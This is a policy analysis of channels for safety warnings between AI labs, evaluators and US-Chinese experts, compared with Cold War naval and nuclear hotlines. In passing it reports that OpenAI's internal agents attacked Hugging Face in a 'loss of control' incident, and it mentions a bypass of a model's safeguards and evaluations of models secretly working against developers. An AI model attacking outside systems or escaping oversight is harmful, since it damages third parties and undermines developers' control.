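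The companies also began talking to each other more. In mid-September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, said this contact had been under way for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). It would have begun, then, some weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The incidents may have led to contact that the companies had not had in calmer months, as Peter Haas's account of experts and uncertainty would predict.

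It is unclear whether joint testing would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed covered only commercial models, but the agents that carried out the attack were internal. A repeat of the 2025 exercise on the same terms would probably have missed them. Anthropic might have found a related weakness in a model that OpenAI had already released, but it would not have seen how OpenAI ran or monitored its agents.

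### Outside evaluators move in

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same access to their systems that employees have. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. Altman also supported an industry standards body and a formal process for reporting serious incidents to the government, according to Mint.

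On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The companies jointly promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, like the Forum's agreement, but the public would more easily notice if a company broke a promise made beside the president.

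By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had offices and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR.

| Company | Evaluator | Work |
|---|---|---|
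| Anthropic | METR | Examines risks, incidents and company practices from inside |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Tests models, including whether they behave as intended |
| OpenAI | METR | Assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Checks whether models could secretly work against their developers |
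| OpenAI | Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These arrangements connect rivals less directly than the Forum does, but METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. It could apply what it learns about good testing at one company to its work at the other without revealing either company's secrets. This may be easier to sustain than having the companies test each other's models, because neither has to show a competitor its unreleased models.

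The main argument has been over what evaluators can publish. Both companies wanted considerable control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. Anthropic then agreed that it could not veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, though it can require narrow redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, which has more limited access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

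Independence is also a problem because the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that depends on a lab for revenue has a reason to avoid a public dispute with that lab, whatever its contract allows it to publish.

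Even with good access, evaluators would still be uncertain about the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said the results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Groups of agents caused the trouble at Hugging Face.

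### Regulators and lawsuits

On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The public learned of the investigation after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that it had begun before the disclosure, so it was not simply a response to the attack.

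In November California sued OpenAI. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that involved a "loss of control", ITPro reported. OpenAI announced its agreements with the four evaluators shortly after the suit. In September it had already promised to give evaluators access, so the lawsuit can't have been the original reason for the agreements, but it didn't stop them. OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

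Legal pressure could discourage companies from warning each other privately. The Forum argued in May that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to penalties or legal liability. A lawyer at a company under investigation may reasonably worry that a candid message to five competitors will end up as evidence. If the investigating agency enforces competition law, rivals may also become more nervous about talking to each other at all. But regulators who punish concealment give companies a reason to report problems early.

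The Forum's known updates through June 2026 all predate the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't show which effect was stronger. The Forum could publish the number of warnings its members exchange each quarter and the usual delay between discovery and notification without revealing the warnings' contents. A sharp fall in the number of warnings after July would suggest that members had become more cautious.

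Embedded evaluators could check some of this, for example by asking when a company learned of an incident and whom it told. But Anthropic does not let METR see legally privileged material. After a serious accident, a company's lawyers often help decide whom to warn and when, so METR may be unable to read the records that show why a warning was late or never sent.

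## Contact between American and Chinese AI developers and scientists

The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members, and no American developer is known to have run joint safety tests with a Chinese one. Most contact between the two countries' AI specialists takes place through universities, think tanks and conferences. Employees of AI companies attend some of these meetings and sign some of the resulting statements. But American and Chinese companies have no known arrangement for warning each other about a dangerous model or a new jailbreak.

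### The Geneva meetings of 2023

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere sent people to two confidential meetings with Chinese AI experts in Geneva, in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which relays the Financial Times story, adds that governments knew about them. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. Its founder said he wanted to draw attention to the risks and opportunities of AI models "shared across the globe", according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024).

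The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest AI companies, did not take part, and neither did Google DeepMind, though it received a briefing, according to DailyAI. The American developers therefore spoke with academics rather than their Chinese competitors. Academics can speak fairly freely about how AI systems might fail because they have no product to protect, but they cannot promise that Tencent will fix a fault or respond to a warning.

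Nobody is known to have announced a third meeting, so these two look more like events than a channel.

### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have lasted longer. The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of Baidu, now works at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum runs the meetings and says in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* that it takes no money from corporate AI labs. Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a signed statement.

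| Meeting | Subject | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Risks from advanced AI | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for developers | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Agreements between states on emergencies, safety assurances from developers, and research on checking safety claims |
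| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups | Tests before release, better protection of infrastructure, and sharing of information about threats |

Some signatories work for AI developers. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing. In Venice, Anthropic's Sam Bowman, who later helped run the joint tests with OpenAI, signed the same statement as Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie. Bowman signed again in Shanghai, alongside a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

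The statement that Zhang signed, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Such signatures complicate the common view, expressed in *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), that the founders of Chinese AI companies, unlike some of their American counterparts, do not warn of a threat to humanity's existence. Chan may still be right about most of the industry, because signing a group statement takes much less conviction than campaigning on the subject.

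The dialogues continued through at least one period of tension between the two governments. The scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, when the official AI dialogue had lapsed and the governments were fighting over tariffs. Afterwards they presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Huanqiu, a state-run Chinese news site, reported the statement approvingly (Gu 2025, *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*), so the Chinese government evidently did not object.

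Contact also continues between meetings. The Safe AI Forum's chief executive led a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). But the gaps between meetings have grown, from four to six months at first to nine months or more since 2024. The London meeting took place before the worst disputes of 2026, so it cannot show whether the dialogues will survive them.

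Chinese and Western researchers also meet in Singapore. Both contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), and experts met again on 18 and 19 May 2026 to prepare a second edition. Its steering committee includes Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This may be the closest link between the American companies' warning system and a leading Chinese lab. However, the contributors take part as individuals, and they discuss research priorities rather than recent incidents at companies.

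### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought experts together to discuss AI in national security. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that these informal talks helped prepare the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. They add that the talks continued and contributed to a 2026 Brookings report on the risks from non-state groups.

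This dialogue has persisted better than any other AI channel between the two countries. It has continued through a pandemic, China's suspension of military contacts in 2022, two changes of American president and a tariff war. It also covers military uses of AI, which are more sensitive than most of what the scientists discuss.

It is harder to say how much it contributed to the Geneva meeting. Biden and Xi had several reasons to talk about AI in 2023, and people who convene unofficial dialogues hope that officials are listening. Other unofficial groups were active too. American and Chinese AI experts met in Thailand in May 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024), so it would be difficult to credit any shared understanding to one group.

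### Safety promises made in parallel

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China, though two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to define the level at which the company would consider risks intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published frameworks. None of the three Chinese signatories is known to have done so by the deadline.

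In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the Chinese government. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, so these commitments covered much more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul ones did. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about how their systems work.

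The newly formed China AI Safety and Development Association hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Wei Kai, who chairs the industry alliance's general working group, signed the scientists' statement in Shanghai that week. So the people who organise Chinese companies' promises know some of the Western researchers who share their concerns.

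Still, two companies can keep identical promises without ever speaking to each other. The Carnegie Endowment argues that, for now, agreeing to do the same things is far less important than each country getting better at building AI safely. It recommends limited exchanges about emerging threats and ways of detecting dangerous abilities. If Carnegie is right, the commitments are useful mainly because they create safety staff in both countries who would have something to exchange.

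### Joint research and the science agreement

Scientists in the two countries have much more contact through ordinary research than through safety dialogues. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 counted an AI publication as one US-China collaboration if it had authors at institutions in both countries. These collaborations roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 and outnumbered those between any other two countries. But they grew by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual growth in the period.

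A more recent count by Wired magazine covers one large AI conference, NeurIPS. Wired used an AI coding tool to search the papers for authors' affiliations, so the numbers are approximate.

| NeurIPS | Papers examined | With authors in both countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,497 | 134 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 5,290 | 141 | 2.7% |

Collaboration did not collapse in the year of the tariff war, but it did not keep up with the conference's growth. Two years of data from one conference cannot establish a trend, and some of the 2025 collaborations began before the worst of the dispute, because NeurIPS papers take months to write. Counting by institution also misses papers that Chinese citizens and Americans write together at the same US institution, though these friendships may matter a great deal for later contact.

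The US-China agreement on scientific cooperation survived by excluding AI work. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979, and their successors renewed it roughly every five years. When it came up for renewal in August 2023, Washington agreed only to two six-month extensions, and the agreement expired in August 2024. On 13 December 2024, the two governments renewed it for five years, backdated to cover the gap.

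The new version covers only basic research and excludes "critical and emerging technologies", a US government category that includes AI. It also adds protections for researchers' safety and rules on sharing data. Because it applies to cooperation between government agencies, it does not stop professors at Stanford and Tsinghua from writing a paper together. But officials in either country could not use it to start a joint project on AI safety. A list of surviving agreements would include this one as restored, even though it is no longer useful for AI.

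### American developers shut out Chinese customers

In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking users in China from its API. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it doesn't serve, even if the companies operate elsewhere. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the authorities, and that they might use Claude to improve competing models.

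These rules make a joint evaluation like OpenAI and Anthropic's harder to run with a Chinese developer, because those two companies tested each other's models through their APIs. Anthropic could make an exception for safety tests, as it said it would for OpenAI in 2025, but it is not known to have offered one to any Chinese developer.

American researchers can test Chinese models more easily, since many Chinese developers publish the files needed to run them. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation that found Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help with biological weapons. Researchers don't need Moonshot's consent to run such a test. Moonshot can learn from the published results, but it learns nothing about American models in return.

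### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but American companies say Chinese rivals distill American models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

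Officials then took up the complaint. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help create K3, as Chen reported. Scott Bessent said Americans were finding "watermarks" of their models in many Chinese ones, according to The Standard's *US China to hold AI talks in September sources say*. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other American agencies formally accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" and said the Chinese government probably knew about them. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

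Outsiders can't easily tell whether a Chinese developer deliberately copied from American models. Text written by American models is common on the internet, so a Chinese model can pick up traces of it unintentionally. A very large number of coordinated accounts would be stronger evidence, but the American companies hold those records and have a commercial interest in the answer.

The official talks went ahead on 20 September, twelve days after the formal accusation. The accusation has probably damaged contact between companies more than it damaged the talks. In spring 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese distillation. The Forum is the main American channel for safety warnings, and it now also serves as a defence against the companies that a wider channel would have to include. An Anthropic engineer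 who wanted to send Moonshot a safety warning would first have to explain it to colleagues who were closing accounts allegedly belonging to Moonshot.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by turning off both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

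Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

The order did not single out China, and Anthropic's rules already excluded Chinese-controlled companies, so it initially affected mostly other people. As written, it would even have covered foreign staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and warned that AI companies might now need to check their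 users' nationality.

In any future channel between American and Chinese labs, a company that promises its foreign partner access for safety tests cannot be sure of keeping that promise if the government can end the access in an afternoon. In most of the cases discussed so far, the parties to a channel decide whether to suspend it, but here a government could close it against the wishes of both labs.

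### A proposal for labs to warn each other

In a report Reuters published on 4 September 2026, Chen wrote that Washington had "floated" the idea of asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks linked to AI. Chen attributed this to one anonymous source who had been briefed on the planned talks. The White House declined to comment. Later summaries of this report describe an American proposal for AI companies in both countries to share threat information.

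After the talks on 20 September, Bessent instead described the incident line between the two governments. The Straits Times listed the lack of private-sector involvement as one of that plan's weaknesses. No lab in either country is known to have agreed to the earlier idea, and there is no public sign that the governments pursued it.

Scientists had suggested something similar in April. In their London statement, printed in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they asked governments to work with industry on sharing "AI-enabled cyber threat indicators". They called arrangements between the leading AI countries "essential" and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Nothing shows that the American officials got the idea from London. Cybersecurity companies have exchanged such indicators for years, so both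 groups could easily have thought of it independently.

An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as the address of a server the attackers used. A lab can share one without describing how its own models work, so indicators are easier to exchange than test results. Cybersecurity also interests both sides. Chan writes that Chinese companies think runaway self-improvement is a long way off, but that Beijing has begun to take the cyber risks of AI seriously.

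*Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, suggests other subjects that rivals could discuss without making each other's models more powerful. These include ways to detect when an AI system is behaving dangerously and methods for keeping groups of interacting agents safe, a concern that no longer seems purely theoretical after the break-in at Hugging Face.

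The law is a serious obstacle in both countries. Meserole told Congress that American companies were unsure what they could share even with each other. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require a company that finds a security flaw in its product to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. An American lab that privately warned a Chinese one of such a flaw would have to assume that the Chinese government would soon know about it, perhaps before anyone had fixed it. Traces of a past attack would be safer to share than unfixed flaws.

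### Deniability and its limits

R. David Edelman, a former American official, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that unofficial dialogue lets participants look for possible overlaps in policy while governments keep "total deniability". That deniability should help such contact survive a crisis.

The scientists' meetings and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue fit that explanation, since both continued after the official AI talks lapsed. The Geneva meetings of 2023 fit it less well. The public did not know about them, which made them more deniable than the other two, but they do not seem to have continued.

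Governments can deny involvement in these meetings, which protects them more than it protects the participants. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative investigated academics over their links to China. A professor with a visa to renew, or a company that could face questions in Congress, may avoid even a non-binding meeting. Most of the Chinese participants work for state universities and laboratories, so Beijing could also end their involvement without announcing it. The Chinese government at least tolerated the meetings that have lasted, and probably approved of them.

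Critics can fairly ask what these meetings have achieved. At the first scientists' meeting, Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The Beijing statement later proposed banning systems that enable cyberattacks. Neither government is known to have adopted that ban, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

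Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Cold War conferences where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons. Many people credit those conferences with helping to make arms control treaties possible, but they began in 1957, 15 years before the treaty limiting missile defences. The AI dialogues have run for three years, which may be too short a time to judge them. If dangerous AI systems develop faster than missile defences did, however, the dialogues will have less time to produce results.

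The best evidence that unofficial contact helps is the role of Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI. Chen's source said Mundie had become an important go-between before the September talks, sounding out Chinese counterparts about American proposals. Deniability made his contact useful, because he could find out what Beijing might accept without committing Washington to it.

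But Mundie had proposals to carry because the two presidents had already decided to talk. In a sudden emergency, this kind of contact would depend much more on luck. If engineers at a Chinese company found an American AI agent inside their network, one of them might know somebody at Anthropic they had met in Venice or Shanghai, and call. The person who answered would have no duty to help and might need a lawyer's permission to say anything useful.

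## The US-Soviet naval agreement and emergency lines

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely around the world. In May 1967 two Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier *Essex* and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. A nervous captain could have mistaken either manoeuvre for an attack. The two navies tried to prevent such mistakes with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It became one of the longest-running safety channels between the superpowers, alongside a hotline for their leaders and, later, two centres for exchanging nuclear notifications.

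### Rules for captains and a yearly meeting

Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists, an American non-profit. The naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical subject and to the negotiators' success in staying "out of the political limelight". The US Navy was also less confident than its size suggested. According to Marolda (1996), in *Conflict and Cooperation*, its chief, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, told a Senate committee in March 1971 that "we would lose" a conventional war with the Soviet Navy.

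The agreement required captains to keep out of the other side's formations, avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic, and stay at a safe distance when spying on a ship. It barred them from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, launching objects towards them or shining lights on their bridges. It also barred pilots from performing aerobatics over ships or dropping dangerous objects near them. Ships had to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together, and normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger shipping or aircraft. A protocol of May 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

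After an incident, each navy sent its account to the other through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Delegations also met once a year to review the incidents. Officers could therefore raise complaints with people who understood ship handling. The agreement had no inspectors or penalties. It relied on commanders' self-control, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs.

US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the naval agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, at a summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. Seventeen days earlier, Nixon had announced that the United States was mining Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam, which Soviet merchant ships used. The mining could have wrecked both the summit and the agreement. But Moscow wanted the summit, where the two sides also signed limits on nuclear weapons, so the signing may be stronger evidence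 of the value of the larger package than of the durability of naval cooperation.

### From the 1973 war to the killing of Major Nicholson

During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the US and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the eastern Mediterranean, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. The fleets did not fight, but it is hard to say how much the new rules contributed, because neither government wanted a naval war. The annual meetings went on as planned.

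The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 came closer to stopping them. In April 1980, while the American landing ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, the Americans counted six Soviet violations of the agreement in eight days. They reported two more incidents later that month. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the chief of naval operations considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already discussed postponing it or moving it to a neutral city because of Afghanistan.

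A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked them out of postponing. He argued that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and insist on renegotiating the agreement, and that the annual review was the proper place to complain about violations. The American delegation went to Moscow two weeks later. This fits the repeated-game prediction that governments hesitate to suspend a channel they may not easily get back, though it also shows that this one came close to being used as a punishment.

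The Americans showed their displeasure by declining the lavish outings that usually accompanied the talks. This annoyed their Soviet hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The plainer format continued under Ronald Reagan. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they went to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. Even so, Winkler describes the talks from 1981 to 1983 as cordial.

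On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard. The next naval review, due in 1984, seems to have taken place on schedule, since the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea* reports that the 1985 review was the first to miss its date.

In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer on an authorised observation mission. Moscow would not apologise or compensate his family. The Pentagon refused to send a military delegation to a ceremony marking 40 years since American and Soviet troops met at the Elbe, and announced that it would cut the social events at the naval talks. The Soviets then cancelled their visit for the talks without a formal explanation. The State Department said both sides still thought the talks important and would look for another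 date.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* blamed Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger for insisting on a strictly business meeting, but Soviet delegations had tolerated fewer dinners since 1980. This time the Pentagon publicly tied the cuts to Nicholson's death, so the Soviet officers would have appeared to accept the punishment if they had come to Washington. Neither side renounced the rules of manoeuvre, and the meetings later resumed. Moscow apologised for the killing in 1988.

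### Did the agreement make the sea safer?

Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". He had no obvious reason to flatter Moscow, but he was giving a general impression, not a count. Reliable before-and-after figures would need a fixed definition of an incident. The voyage of one ship, the *Harlan County*, for example, led to eight American complaints in a month, but the Soviets might have counted none of them, or counted the ship's presence as the provocation.

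Even an exact count showing a sharp fall in incidents would leave the cause uncertain. The agreement came at the end of a bad period, when some improvement was likely anyway. Relations between the two governments were also improving, and the US Navy shrank considerably after the Vietnam War, so fewer American ships were at sea. Both navies negotiated because they were worried about accidents, and that worry may have led them to discipline reckless captains even without an agreement. But the count could also hide a real improvement, because a new complaints procedure encourages officers to report things they would once have ignored.

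Lehman's description of how the meetings worked is better evidence. He said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets also complained about how American pilots approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. A general thaw would not explain why particular practices stopped after particular complaints, and there was no thaw in 1983. Still, our only source for this sequence is Lehman, the American navy secretary.

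Moscow eventually signed similar agreements with 11 other NATO members, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The 1998 US agreement with China set up consultations on safety at sea but did not set comparable rules for manoeuvring.

### The leaders' hotline and the nuclear centres

The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 was a teletype link. Written messages gave each side time to translate accurately and avoided the risk of a leader saying something careless on the telephone. The two governments first used it in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged messages about a ceasefire. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, Soviet commanders could see American aircraft heading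 towards it but could not see why, so Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were going to investigate.

A leaders' line is poorly suited to routine messages, and the near misses of 1983 led some Americans to think a second channel was needed. Weeks after the shooting down of the Korean airliner, Soviet early-warning equipment falsely reported five American missiles, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had signed the naval agreement, were already promoting centres that would watch for dangerous events around the clock. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces how their proposal became an agreement, signed on 15 September 1987.

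Nunn and Warner had wanted the centres to help manage crises and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. The governments settled for a secure message service between the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry to carry notifications required by other agreements. CIA reports from the talks indicate that the American delegation proposed wider roles, including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviets insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters. These reports are evidence against the suspicion among some Americans that the Reagan administration had weakened the idea to keep Congress out of the negotiations.

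Although its job was narrow, the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviets in its first year. It later handled more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country's deployed long-range nuclear weapons. Officers are on duty at all hours and test the line with their Russian counterparts every two hours, so they soon know if nobody is answering. Governments with a rarely used hotline may find this out only in an emergency.

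On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military link to Moscow just as American forces were going on high alert. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket. The scientists had informed the Russian foreign ministry beforehand, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radar. Russian forces went on alert, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike.

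Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have delivered the Norwegian notice to the right people. That seems likely, because the centre belongs to the defence ministry. They also acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental war. Gottemoeller led the American negotiation of New START, so she is not a neutral judge of the system that served the treaty. The 1995 case does establish the narrower point that a government can receive a warning in good time and still be caught by surprise if the ministry that receives it doesn't pass it on.

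### What stopped and what continued after 2014

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 damaged most of its military contact with the West, but New START inspections and notifications continued, and so did the naval reviews. In April 2016 Russian jets repeatedly flew close to the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, coming within an estimated 30 feet. The two navies still met two months later and reaffirmed the agreement that forbids such flying (Stars and Stripes, 2016), even though Russian pilots were ignoring it.

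The navies met again in each of the next three years. The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020, and the delegations returned to Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Neither navy is known to have announced another review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Unless officers have met quietly, the review has lapsed, though neither country has withdrawn from the agreement.

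The nuclear notifications survived better at first. Russia and the United States exchanged data on their nuclear forces as usual in September 2022. In October, Russia told Washington in advance about its annual nuclear exercise, while it was accusing Ukraine of preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb". Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, said such notices "ensure that we are not taken by surprise", according to PBS News' *Pentagon says Russia has given notice of routine nuclear drills*.

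Other parts of the treaty were already failing. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let the Americans resume them. It then called off a meeting of the treaty's commission a day before it was due to start. That decision was made "at the political level", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*, and so by someone above the commission's specialists.

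Russia suspended its participation in New START on 28 February 2023 and stopped sending the notifications the treaty required, such as updates on the location of missiles and launchers. The United States withheld its half-yearly data in March, after establishing that Russia would not send its own, and stopped its treaty notifications on 1 June. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) described the US steps as reversible and meant to bring Russia back to compliance. The United States kept sending notices of missile launches and major exercises because separate agreements of 1988 and 1989 require them.

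Russia had been sending more than 1,000 messages a year, but American officials expected the new total to be less than a tenth of the 2019 level (Hammer, 2023, *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*). Only occasional launch notices still arrived, but both countries kept the line staffed.

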